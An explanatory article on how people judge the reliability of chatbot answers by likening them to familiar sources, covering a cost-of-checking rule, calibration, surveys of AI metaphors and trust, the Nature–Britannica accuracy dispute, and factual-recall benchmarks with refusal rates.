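# How people use familiar sources as a guide to trusting AI answers

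## What it means to judge an AI answer by a familiar kind of source

Many people who ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT a question don't know enough to tell whether the answer is right. One way they can decide how much to believe it is by comparing the chatbot to a familiar source, such as a textbook, a blogger, a calculator or a doctor, and assuming the chatbot is wrong about as often as that source. Psychologists call this kind of shortcut a heuristic, a simple rule for making a judgment without examining all the evidence.

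Suppose a tenant who knows no chemistry asks a chatbot whether a certain cleaner is safe for removing a stain from a marble worktop, and the chatbot says yes. He could respond to the same answer differently depending on the kind of source he compares it to. If he treats it like a line in a chemistry textbook, he pictures a qualified author and a careful editor behind it, expects very few mistakes, and starts cleaning. If he treats it like a post by an unknown blogger, he pictures a stranger who may know nothing about stone, and he asks a stonemason first.

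When a person judges an AI answer by a familiar group of sources, that group is the answer's reference class, and the person expects the answer to be about as accurate as they believe the group to be. A tenant who likens a chatbot's answer to a textbook, and believes textbooks are right 97 times in 100, will expect much the same of the chatbot. That expectation can be wrong even if the figure for textbooks is correct, because authors and editors make textbooks accurate, and no editor read the chatbot's reply.

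### The reference class problem

The term "reference class" comes from statistics. To estimate the chance that a particular aircraft will crash, an analyst might count crashes among all aircraft, among aircraft of the same make, or among those its airline flew over the past ten years. The aircraft belongs to all these groups, and each gives a different figure. Statisticians and philosophers call the choice between them the reference class problem, and have no agreed rule for making it.

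The tenant's answer raises the same difficulty. It can be classed as a chatbot answer, a chemistry answer, or an answer about a branded household product. Suppose the chatbot gets 95% of chemistry questions right but only 75% of questions about branded products. Both figures apply to this answer. A narrower class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer past answers to judge by, and nobody has a record of how often this chatbot is right about using this cleaner on marble. A class that contains only this answer has an accuracy of either 0% or 100%, and the tenant can't tell which without already knowing whether the answer is right.

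In principle, a person could track how often a chatbot's own answers are right instead of comparing it to a familiar source. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well people do this. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and gave a new answer to each. The researchers had instructed some assistants to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for a wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed assistants with a good record 67% of the time and assistants with a bad record 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the always-wrong assistants 48% of the time and the always-right ones 38%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two kinds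 were equally persuasive. Someone who cannot check a chatbot's answers gets no such feedback, so the error rate of a familiar source may be the only one available to them.

### Source credibility and trust in machines

Psychologists were studying how the name on a message affects belief in it long before chatbots existed. They call a source's believability its credibility, and a label that affects belief independently of the content a source cue. At Yale, Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, had students read short articles on disputed questions and varied only the name at the end. For an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, some students saw the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class rated trustworthy, and others saw the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% rated trustworthy. Across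 four topics, the net share of readers who moved toward the article's position was 23.0% under a trusted name and 6.6% under a distrusted one. Both groups did about equally well on a quiz about the facts, so the name affected belief but not learning. The main comparison includes only 61 students, and because it concerns matters of opinion, it does not show that readers were wrong to consider the source.

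Later work by Hovland and others divided credibility into expertise and honesty, which they understood as having no motive to lie. Researchers still measure both. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) reports that people rated a chatbot higher on expertise and trustworthiness when it corrected its own error than when an outside source did. Expertise is fairly easy to apply to a chatbot, as a measure of how much it gets right, but honesty is harder to apply because a motive to lie is something a person has.

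The standard account of trust in machines is *Trust in automation* (2004), in which Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa, reviewed research on systems such as autopilots and automated factory controls. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They note that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. They want people's trust to match what a system can do, which may mean trusting it less as well as more. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted their automated navigation system too much. After it malfunctioned, they let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers because they trusted them too little, and so lost the benefit of them.

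Lee and See also describe trust by category, which is close to what the tenant is doing. People trust an engineer they have never met because engineers are educated and regulated. Such trust takes little effort, but it can easily collapse when circumstances are abnormal or the person has picked the wrong category. Lee and See warned that a computer program's manner could lead users to put it in the wrong category and form "distorted expectations" of what it can do. Most of their evidence on this point came from relations between people, so they were predicting that the effect would extend to machines. Chatbots that write in the even, orderly prose of a reference book are an obvious place to look for it.

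### Trust is a belief and reliance is an action

When an answer is either right or wrong, trust is a belief about how likely the source is to be right. Reliance is what the person does with the answer: accept it, check it or ignore it. Lee and See distinguish the two because other things also affect reliance, such as workload, lack of time and people's confidence in their own ability. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. For example, a tenant may doubt the answer but use the cleaner anyway because guests are at the door, while another may believe the answer but still call a stonemason because the landlord is strict.

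When people talk about trusting an answer, they often confuse how likely it is to be right with whether to act on it. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible answers from chatbots. One participant reported trusting the information 100% "if it's ok to be wrong" and 70–80% if it had to be correct. Taken literally, this makes little sense, because an answer does not become more accurate when less depends on it. The stakes instead affect how much harm an error would do, and therefore what it is sensible to do with the answer.

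Reliance is also hard to observe. In the same survey, 38% of chatbot users said they always verify the answers they get, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied records of real conversations, including 368,644 cases in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could in principle be checked. In 28.7% of these cases, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. The two sets of figures do not contradict each other, because the records leave out anything users looked up elsewhere, and people may overstate in a survey how careful they are. A user who moves on without comment may trust the answer, may have checked it in another window, or may not care.

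Reliance can fail in two ways, which Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, set out as a simple grid:

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts it | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| The person rejects it | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The more famous cases are of overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a chatbot had invented. Underreliance seldom makes the news, because a person who ignores a correct answer usually never finds out. But the grid classifies results, not decisions. Accepting an answer that is very probably right, on a matter of no importance, is a good decision, yet the grid counts it as overreliance if the answer turns out to be wrong. Judging the decision itself also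 requires considering how much each kind of mistake would matter.

### When an answer deserves a check

Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right, *c* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *k* the cost of a check that reveals the truth. A person who accepts the answer unchecked loses *c* with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*c*. A person who checks pays *k* every time and avoids the loss. Accepting without checking is therefore better when

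(1 − *p*)*c* < *k*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − *k*/*c*.

If the bus fare to the stonemason is $5 and a ruined worktop would cost the tenant $100 of his deposit, he should accept the answer unchecked only if *p* is above 1 − 5/100, or 0.95. If he asks about using the same cleaner on a marble coaster worth $10, the threshold falls to 1 − 5/10, or 0.5. Suppose he thinks the chatbot has an 80% chance of being right. Skipping the check then costs him $20 on average for the worktop and $2 for the coaster, so the $5 bus ride makes sense only for the worktop, even though he trusts the chatbot equally in both cases. The survey participant who reported two levels of trust may well have been following a rule like this one and mistakenly describing it as a difference in trust.

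Under this rule, the choice of comparison matters only when the threshold lies between the accuracies of the sources being compared. Suppose the tenant thinks textbooks are right 97% of the time and unknown bloggers 70%. The threshold for the worktop is 95%, so he would clean it himself if he likened the chatbot to a textbook, but go to a stonemason if he likened it to a blogger. Both figures are well above the threshold for the coaster, so he can start cleaning it without deciding which source the chatbot resembles.

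Weather forecasters use a rule of the same form. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, consider someone who can take a precaution at cost *C* against bad weather that would cause a loss *L*. That person should take the precaution whenever the forecast probability of the bad weather exceeds *C*/*L*. The two rules are identical if a wrong answer replaces the bad weather and a check replaces the precaution.

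Some evidence suggests that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, at least roughly. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money, and also when the AI's explanation was easier to follow, which made checking easier. But a maze is a favorable case, because anyone willing to trace the path can see whether a suggestion is right, while the tenant has to find someone who knows about marble.

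Many real checks are also weaker than the rule assumes. If a check catches only half of all wrong answers, it prevents only half of the expected loss, so accepting the answer unchecked is better when (1 − *p*)*c*/2 is less than *k*. For the worktop, this lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 because the check is less useful, not because the answer is safer. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure may be a weak check of this kind, since, as Biswas and Lin point out, this can send the user back to the system that made the claim.

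### Calibration and discrimination

Comparing an AI with a familiar source gives the rule the value it needs for *p*. Whether that value is good depends on two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. For example, about 80% of the answers a person gives 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

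Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, each get the same 100 answers from a chatbot, and 80 of them are right. Ana gives every answer 80% confidence. She is perfectly calibrated, but she can't tell which 20 answers are wrong. Ben sorts the answers into two piles of 50, giving each answer in the first pile 98% confidence and each answer in the second 62%. In the first pile, 49 answers are right, and in the second, 31 are. Ben is as well calibrated as Ana, but he can also discriminate to some extent between right and wrong answers.

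The difference saves Ben money. With *k* = 5 and *c* = 100, as for the worktop, the threshold is 95%. Ana's 80% is below that for every answer, so she has to check all 100, which costs 500. Ben accepts his 98% pile, loses 100 on the one wrong answer in it, and spends 250 checking the other pile, for a total of 350. Someone who knew exactly which 20 answers to check would spend only 100. Palmer and Richardson rate weather forecasts on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 1 and a user who knows only how often the bad weather occurs scores 0. On that scale, Ana scores 0 and Ben scores 0.375, because he saves 150 of a possible 400.

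Calibration still matters when discrimination is good. If Ben sorted the answers into the same two piles but was 90% confident in one and 50% confident in the other, neither confidence level would reach the threshold, and he would check every answer, as Ana does.

A person who decides once and for all that chatbots are like textbooks, or like bloggers, is in Ana's position. Even if the borrowed figure is exactly right on average, it is the same for every answer, so it cannot help to pick out the bad ones. Lee and See call a related idea functional specificity, the degree to which trust follows the abilities of a system's separate parts rather than those of the whole system. A tenant who treats the chatbot as a textbook on general chemistry and as a blogger on branded cleaners has more specific trust than one who uses a single comparison for everything. This helps him only if the chatbot is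 in fact more accurate on general chemistry than on branded cleaners.

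## Which comparisons people make and how trust varies with them

People who supply their own comparison draw on a much wider range than the tenant's choice of a textbook or a blogger. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected comparisons from 12,933 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. They recruited about 1,000 people a month through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, but skipped some months because of technical problems, leaving 12 months of data.

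The researchers asked participants, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" Participants completed "AI is like…" in their own words and gave a reason. The researchers kept 11,790 valid metaphors after discarding other answers, including 276 that closely resembled ChatGPT's replies to the question.

To group them, they used software that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering program then sorted about 80% of the metaphors into 50 clusters. The researchers merged clusters that seemed to express the same idea, such as one about a chef combining ingredients and one about stringing ideas together, until they agreed on 20 groups. Finally, they added each leftover metaphor to the nearest group if it was similar enough, which left about one in ten without a group. These are some of the groups:

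| Group | Share of metaphors | A participant's words |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | "A calculator" |
| Brain | 10% | "an electronic brain" |
| Search engine | 9% | "like if google pretended to be a human" |
| Assistant | 8% | "not always perfect and can be prone to making mistakes" |
| Library | 5% | "A very good, indexable encyclopedia" |
| Teacher | 3% | "like a professor because it always has the answer" |
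| Friend | 2% | "A smart friend because they know the answers" |

Others compared AI to a robot, a computer, a genie, a child, a distorted mirror or a thief (0.5% of cases). None of the 20 groups is a doctor or a blogger. People might take a question to a search engine, an assistant, a library, a teacher or a friend, and these groups make up about 27% of the metaphors. Many of the rest would be hard to use as a reference class because they have no known accuracy rate.

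People can compare AI to the same kind of familiar source but have different error rates in mind. In the friend group, one participant described a friend who knows everything, and another a friend who is very knowledgeable but sometimes makes up details. The tool group includes both calculators and hammers. Participants only occasionally gave a figure, such as the one who compared AI to an uncle who is "right 50% of time." It is therefore hard to infer from a person's choice of source how accurate they expect the answer to be, unless they also say how accurate they think that source is.

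These answers are limited as evidence of trust because Cheng and colleagues asked people how AI works, not how far they believe it. Someone who calls AI a brain may only mean that it processes information, and might compare a particular AI answer to something else. The sample was also younger than the country's population, although Cheng and colleagues describe it as nationally representative. Its average age was 37.6, and only 2.7% of the participants in the first month were 65 or older.

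### From computers to teachers and friends

The metaphors became more human-like during the study. Cheng and colleagues measured this with a language model that estimated whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it." "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher," so the teacher metaphor counts as human-like. They scored each metaphor's warmth and competence by how close its meaning was to words that people associate with those qualities, using a list of 6,180 words.

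Human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and comparisons to computers and search engines less common. The competence score reflects the associations of the words people used, and "friend" suggests less competence than "computer", so the score could fall even if people did not expect more errors. Each month's figures come from new participants, so they do not show whether any individual changed their mind.

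The data end in August 2024, and chatbots have since become far more capable and more widely used. The shares are best read as a record of the first year and a half of ChatGPT's popularity and may not describe the comparisons people make now.

### How well metaphors predict trust

After giving their metaphor, participants rated how much they agreed that AI will produce accurate output, have a positive effect on most people, and be safe and secure to use. Cheng and colleagues combined the three ratings into a trust score. They then tested how much of the variation in these scores they could predict from other facts about the participants.

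Age, gender, race, the month of the survey and how much people used AI accounted for 12% of the variation. Adding the 20 metaphor groups raised this to 15%, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21%. Cheng and colleagues correctly describe the total as 75% more than demographics and use explain alone, but the metaphor groups added only three of the nine extra percentage points, and most of the variation remained unexplained.

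People who likened AI to a brain or a god trusted it noticeably more than others did, and people who likened it to a thief trusted it noticeably less, even after the researchers accounted for warmth and competence scores. Comparisons to assistants, friends, teachers and libraries were also associated with higher trust, but only when the analysis left out those scores. This suggests that how favorably people spoke of AI mattered more than which source they named.

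The trust score also differs from the *p* of the checking rule, the chance that an answer is right, because only one of the score's three statements concerns accuracy. Someone who expects correct answers but fears that AI will harm society would get a middling score, as would someone who expects mediocre answers and no harm. The researchers did not measure the accuracy of any AI answers, so their results cannot show which comparisons led people to trust AI too much or too little.

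It is also unclear whether thinking of AI as a friend makes people trust it, or whether they choose a friendly comparison because they already trust it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their survey cannot show which comes first.

### What happened when researchers supplied the comparison

An experiment can separate them by assigning comparisons at random. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, did this in November 2024 with 470 American adults who had no special knowledge of AI. Some watched no video, and the others watched one of three, each less than five minutes long:

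- The machine video explained that a language model writes by predicting the most probable next word.
- The tool video showed what people can do with a language model, such as summarize a text or brainstorm.
- The companion video presented language models as social partners that might be able to connect with their users.

Participants then rated how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things, on a scale from 1 to 7. The companion group's ratings averaged 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The difference came from capacities for thought and emotion. Every group rated bodily capacities close to 1.

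When Chen and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the results that language models produce, the group shown the tool video averaged 4.77 out of 7 and the group shown the companion video averaged 4.31, with the machine and no-video groups in between. The tool and companion videos affected trust differently, but it is not clear whether the tool video raised trust, the companion video lowered it, or both.

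Presenting AI as more human did not make people say they trusted its output more. This seems to conflict with the metaphor study, where warm comparisons went with higher trust. People who already trusted AI may have chosen warmer metaphors, or the difference may come from what the studies measured. Chen and colleagues asked only about the results that models produce, while Cheng and colleagues also asked about safety and effects on society, where a friendly image might help more.

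Chen and colleagues tested reliance in a second experiment in August 2025, with 604 new participants. After watching the same videos, or none, each person answered eight hard factual questions with the help of replies from an invented AI system called Theta. The researchers had prepared half the replies to be right and half to be wrong, and half of each kind contradicted themselves. One question was whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and one reply said that diving there was possible and then that the authorities had banned it completely. The researchers counted participants as relying on Theta when their final answer matched Theta's.

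Chen and colleagues found no sign that the videos changed how often people relied on Theta overall. But people who had watched the machine video followed the self-contradictory replies less often than the others did, possibly because learning that a model predicts words made them more alert to contradictions. The tool and companion videos did not reduce how often people followed these replies.

That alertness could not have helped them much in this experiment, because the self-contradictory replies were right as often as the consistent ones. It would help with a real chatbot whose self-contradictory answers are wrong more often than its consistent ones. The machine comparison would then help people tell right answers from wrong ones, instead of just raising or lowering their trust in every answer.

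Chen and colleagues measured trust in one group of people and reliance in another, nine months apart, so the two experiments do not show that people's trust changed while their reliance stayed the same. A short video is also a weak influence compared with months of using a chatbot. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a comparison will change what people do with AI answers just because it changes what they say about AI.

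### How students judge individual answers

A comparison gives people an expectation before they read an answer, but they can also look for clues in the answer itself. Choi, Bak and colleagues, in *College Students’ Credibility Assessments of GenAI-Generated Information for Academic Tasks*, interviewed 25 American students about this between April and June 2023. Most of the students were using ChatGPT 3.5, an early version that usually gave no sources. The researchers identified five heuristics in what the students told them:

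- **Agreement with other sources.** Students compared the answer with a Google search, the work of classmates or the opinion of an expert.
- **Agreement with their own knowledge.** Students accepted an answer that fitted what they already believed.
- **Meeting expectations.** Students ran the code, tried the sum on a calculator or compared the text with the instructions for an assignment.
- **Agreement with itself.** Students asked again in different words to see if the answer changed.
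- **Endorsement by others.** Students thought better of ChatGPT's answers because people on social media recommended it.

Few of these would help the tenant. He knows no chemistry, so he cannot compare the answer with his own knowledge, and trying the cleaner on the worktop is the risk he wants to avoid. Looking for another source would be a real check, but it takes time. It is easier to ask the chatbot again or go by its reputation, but the chatbot may repeat a mistake, and its reputation is the same for every answer.

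Choi and colleagues also list ten cues, the features of an answer or a program that students used in applying these rules. Seven concern the content: references, facts, computer code, clichés, tone, length and layout. The other three are the type of interface, its appearance and the version of the model. Some cues can reveal an error directly, as when a student looks up a reference and finds that it does not exist. Others, such as tone and appearance, are much less closely related to accuracy.

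One student, who said he was very bad at grammar, asked ChatGPT to correct his LinkedIn posts. He could not judge the grammar, so he checked whether the result sounded natural and asked for something simpler when it sounded "like Shakespeare." This was a reasonable way to check the style, but not the grammar he wanted help with.

The students also made comparisons, but did not always draw the expected conclusion. One said ChatGPT "is a tool at the end of the day" and gave this as a reason to verify its answers, although the tool group in the video experiment reported the most trust. Another preferred ChatGPT to Google for serious work because search results seemed full of opinions and ChatGPT seemed unbiased.

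Whether students checked an answer also depended on what they needed it for. Most thought answers for coursework and research were worth checking, but one would not bother to check information about cooking, and another would probably skip the check when in a hurry. These reasons roughly match the considerations in the checking rule, the harm an error would do and the time and effort a check takes. The interviews are evidence that these habits exist, but not of how common they are, since 17 of the 25 students studied information science and all described their own behavior from memory.

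### Trust by task

A person can also trust the same chatbot more for some tasks than for others. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) reports a survey of 115 University of Edinburgh students, 77 of them in computer science, who rated their trust in ChatGPT for 11 tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. Average trust was highest for summarizing (3.05), explaining (3.02) and coding (3.01), lower for gathering information (2.86) and problem-solving (2.52), and lowest for entertainment (2.22) and finding references (2.19).

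This is the kind of specific trust Lee and See recommended, and some students had good reasons for it. One computer science student trusted ChatGPT to find mistakes in code because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug." He could see at once if it had failed. Another had stopped trusting it for complex questions after looking up references and finding they did not exist. But Bouyzourn and Birch did not test ChatGPT on the 11 tasks, so nobody can tell from the survey whether the students' ranking was correct.

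The students also rated their trust in ChatGPT overall, and their average of about 3.2 was higher than for any of the 11 tasks. The two scales had different labels, which may explain the gap. People may also recall ChatGPT's successes when asked about it in general and its failures when asked about a specific task. If so, general surveys would overstate how much people trust a chatbot for a particular task.

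Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week trusted it more than those who used it less, with averages of 3.43 and 2.85. Frequent use may build trust, but people who trust a chatbot also have more reason to use it. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT less than those who did not or were unsure, with averages of 3.06 and 3.35. Of the seven qualities in the survey, how expert ChatGPT seemed had the strongest connection with trust. How human it seemed had no significant connection, and one interviewed student said that attempts to sound human made her distrust it because she felt tricked.

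Bouyzourn and Birch found that trust in ChatGPT's references predicted overall trust better than trust in any other task did, although its references were known to be unreliable. They take this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it. The evidence is weak. The correlation was a modest 0.31, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and students trusted references less than anything else on the list. Bouyzourn and Birch also did not observe whether any students accepted false references, as automation bias would lead them to do.

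### Surveys of use and trust

Larger surveys measure how common trust in chatbots is, but not which comparisons people base it on. The *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), from the Reuters Institute, a center for the study of journalism at Oxford, draws on a survey in nine countries, including Argentina, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the six countries with earlier data, the share of people who use generative AI every week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). It reached 51% by 2026, according to *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), a summary by one of the new survey's authors. In the week before the 2026 survey, 18% had used AI to answer factual questions, 20% to get advice and 9% to get news.

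Across the nine countries, 75% of these users said they trusted the answers to factual questions, 76% trusted the advice and 72% trusted the news. These figures don't measure how accurate users think the answers are. Someone who thinks a chatbot is right 80% of the time and someone who thinks it is right 99% of the time may both say they trust it, though the first has more reason to check an answer before acting on it. The figures also leave out people who avoid chatbots because they distrust them.

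Small differences between surveys can greatly change the result. The institute's separate *Digital News Report 2026* found that only 44% of active users trust AI-generated news, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. The two surveys cover different sets of countries, and people may react differently to "AI-generated news" than to an answer they asked for themselves.

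Comparing trust in chatbots with trust in other sources is harder still. The journalism site iMEdD Lab reports that in the *Digital News Report 2026*, the general public's trust in news fell to its lowest level since 2015, but the figures for chatbots cover only people who use them. A fair comparison would require asking the same people about both.

The *Generative AI and News Report* includes one direct comparison among the reasons people gave for using AI. Only 21% said they get more reliable information from it than from other sources, while 64% chose speed and ease and 56% liked being able to ask questions in ordinary language. The other 79% did not necessarily think AI less reliable, since they may have thought it about as good or had other reasons for using it. Simon concludes that trust is not the main reason people use these systems. Growing use is therefore poor evidence of growing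 trust, and measures of use or trust don't show how often people act on an answer without checking it. Someone may ask a chatbot how long to boil an egg because it is quicker than searching, and follow the answer without a firm view of how often chatbots are right.

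## Treating the answer like a textbook or encyclopedia

About one in twenty of the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected compared AI to a library or something similar, such as an encyclopedia. Someone who treats a chatbot's answer this way believes it without checking, at least for ordinary purposes. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus, a philosopher at the University at Albany, gives an example of this kind of belief. When a retailer's website lists a product as out of stock, he believes it, acts on it and would repeat it to anyone who asked. He knows the website is sometimes wrong, but he doesn't look for confirmation.

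If the tenant likens the chatbot to a textbook and expects it to be right 97% of the time, the checking rule makes a check worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than about 33 times as much as the check. If checking costs him a $5 bus fare, "ordinary purposes" are those where a mistake would cost less than about $167, and he would accept the chatbot's word for them.

### What earns a reference work its trust

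People rarely check what an encyclopedia says, because they assume someone else already has. Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) describes how the company's editors work with thousands of scholars, continuously revise and check articles, and correct errors that readers report. The company was defending its reputation, but readers of any reference work depend on something like this process. Nobody reviews a chatbot's individual answers this way, although developers test the chatbot on a sample of questions before releasing it.

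A reference work also shows the same text to many people. If a chemistry textbook wrongly calls a cleaner safe for marble, a stonemason may read it, notice the error and complain. Only the tenant who asked the chatbot reads its answer, and he asked because he didn't know. Magnus points out that a chatbot's output depends on the wording of the question and on the earlier conversation, so another tenant who asks the same thing in different words may get a different answer. Wikipedia's text changes too, but everyone who opens an article at a given moment sees the same words, and anyone can look up the earlier versions.

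Unlike a textbook, which gives a fact to everyone who finds the right page, a chatbot can also fail to produce a fact that its model has stored. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) describes research by Google and the Technion, an Israeli university, which found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested but failed to recall a third without extra reasoning.

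Corrections also work differently. When editors fix an encyclopedia entry, every later reader sees the corrected version. If the tenant points out a mistake to the chatbot, it may correct itself in that conversation and still give the next person the wrong answer. Developers can retrain a model, but Magnus notes that when a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, it may have improved in general, or its developers may have fixed only that answer.

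The usual reasons for trusting an encyclopedia don't apply to chatbots, so any trust in a chatbot has to rest on evidence about the chatbot itself. This doesn't mean that chatbots are less accurate than encyclopedias.

### How often encyclopedias are wrong

In December 2005, the science journal Nature published a comparison of Wikipedia and Britannica called *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*. Nature's news staff sent experts 50 pairs of entries on topics from a wide range of sciences. Each pair had one entry from each encyclopedia's website, and the experts weren't told which was which. They looked for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements, and the staff counted the problems in the 42 usable reviews.

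They counted 162 errors in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per entry. Only eight, four in each encyclopedia, were serious, such as a misinterpretation of an important concept. The worst pair of entries was on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev, with 19 errors in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica. One minor error was calling him the 14th child in his family when he was the 13th. Michael Twidale, an information scientist, told Nature that people would find the number of errors in Britannica shocking, because they treat printed encyclopedias as the gold standard.

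Britannica demanded a retraction from Nature. It objected to Nature's claim that Wikipedia "comes close" to Britannica, because Wikipedia had a third more inaccuracies. It also objected that Nature had counted trivial and fundamental mistakes alike and had not checked its experts' claims. One expert had marked the correct spelling of the Italian town Crotone as an error.

Other objections were about what the experts had read. Some entries came from Britannica's yearbook or its encyclopedia for students. The expert on lipids saw only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article, then listed as omissions points that the rest of the article covered. According to Britannica, Nature's staff also combined parts of two articles into one entry on a chemical reaction and added words of their own.

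Nature (2006) refused to retract its study. It replied that it had compared the two websites, which included the yearbook and student material, and had shortened entries from both. It admitted that it had not checked the experts' claims, but argued that any mistakes would not favor either encyclopedia because the experts did not know which one they were reading. It also noted that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the points the experts raised.

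This defends the comparison well against the experts' own mistakes. It is less convincing about the excerpts, because the staff who cut the entries knew where they came from, and cutting a long article creates omissions. It also doesn't show that the totals are right, since experts who are too strict with both encyclopedias inflate both counts. But even if Britannica was right about everything it disputed, more than half of its 123 inaccuracies would remain, or about one and a half per entry.

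These figures are for the two encyclopedias' 2005 coverage of 42 science topics. Nature did not examine textbooks, so its results don't support the tenant's 97% figure for them.

### Why errors per entry are not an accuracy rate

Three errors per entry can't be compared directly with a chatbot's 79% accuracy on questions, because an entry's error rate depends on how many statements it contains. If an entry contains 100 statements that an expert could check, three false ones leave it 97% accurate. If it contains only 30, they leave it 90% accurate. Nature did not report how many statements each entry contained. Some of the inaccuracies it counted were also omissions, which don't mislead readers but leave them without an answer, as when a chatbot declines to respond.

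The facts differ in difficulty too. Nature's experts judged everything in an entry, including the basic facts that any source would get right. Designers of AI tests often leave out easy questions, because a test that every model passes can't show which model is better. A fair comparison would give the same questions to a chatbot and to a person with an encyclopedia.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), from Google, allows a partial comparison between AI models and Wikipedia. It includes questions that models must answer from memory, and Wikipedia supports every correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the best overall score, got 76.4% of these questions right. A person who found and understood the right Wikipedia articles would get nearly all of them right, so Wikipedia was the better source for these facts. However, the test cannot reveal Wikipedia's own mistakes, because it relies on Wikipedia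 for the answers.

### Wrong answers and refusals

A model that doesn't know an answer can guess or decline to answer, and a single accuracy score hides the difference. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, report both. Their test has 1,000 questions with short answers, such as the date of birth of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. Models had to answer from memory, without searching the web. These are the results for three leading models of the time:

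| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of its answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 54.1% |

A user who has received an answer needs to know how likely it is to be right, which is the *p* of the checking rule. The last column gives this figure, and it is nearly the same for all three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost three times as many right answers as Claude Opus 4, but Claude Opus 4 answered far fewer questions and gave far fewer wrong answers.

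These figures are much lower than the accuracy a user would see on everyday questions. Haas and colleagues started from an already difficult test and then favored questions that several leading models had answered wrongly. Models have also improved since. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro, released later that year, got 72.1% right.

How often a model declines to answer depends partly on how people ask. When the research group Epoch AI asked models the same 1,000 questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%, according to the group's *SimpleQA Verified*. In August 2026, the group began telling models that this was a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Among the models it retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. A user who presses a chatbot for its best guess may likewise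 get an answer it would otherwise have withheld, and that answer is probably less reliable than those it gives without being pressed.

*AA-Omniscience*, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, gives models the opposite instruction: to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health, business and software. They intended the questions to be so hard that only an expert would know the answers. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models again have to answer from memory, and their main score is

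100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions.

A model that declines every question scores 0, and so does one that gets half right and half wrong. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above 0. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly. GPT-5 got 39% right but scored below 0 because it got about 49% wrong.

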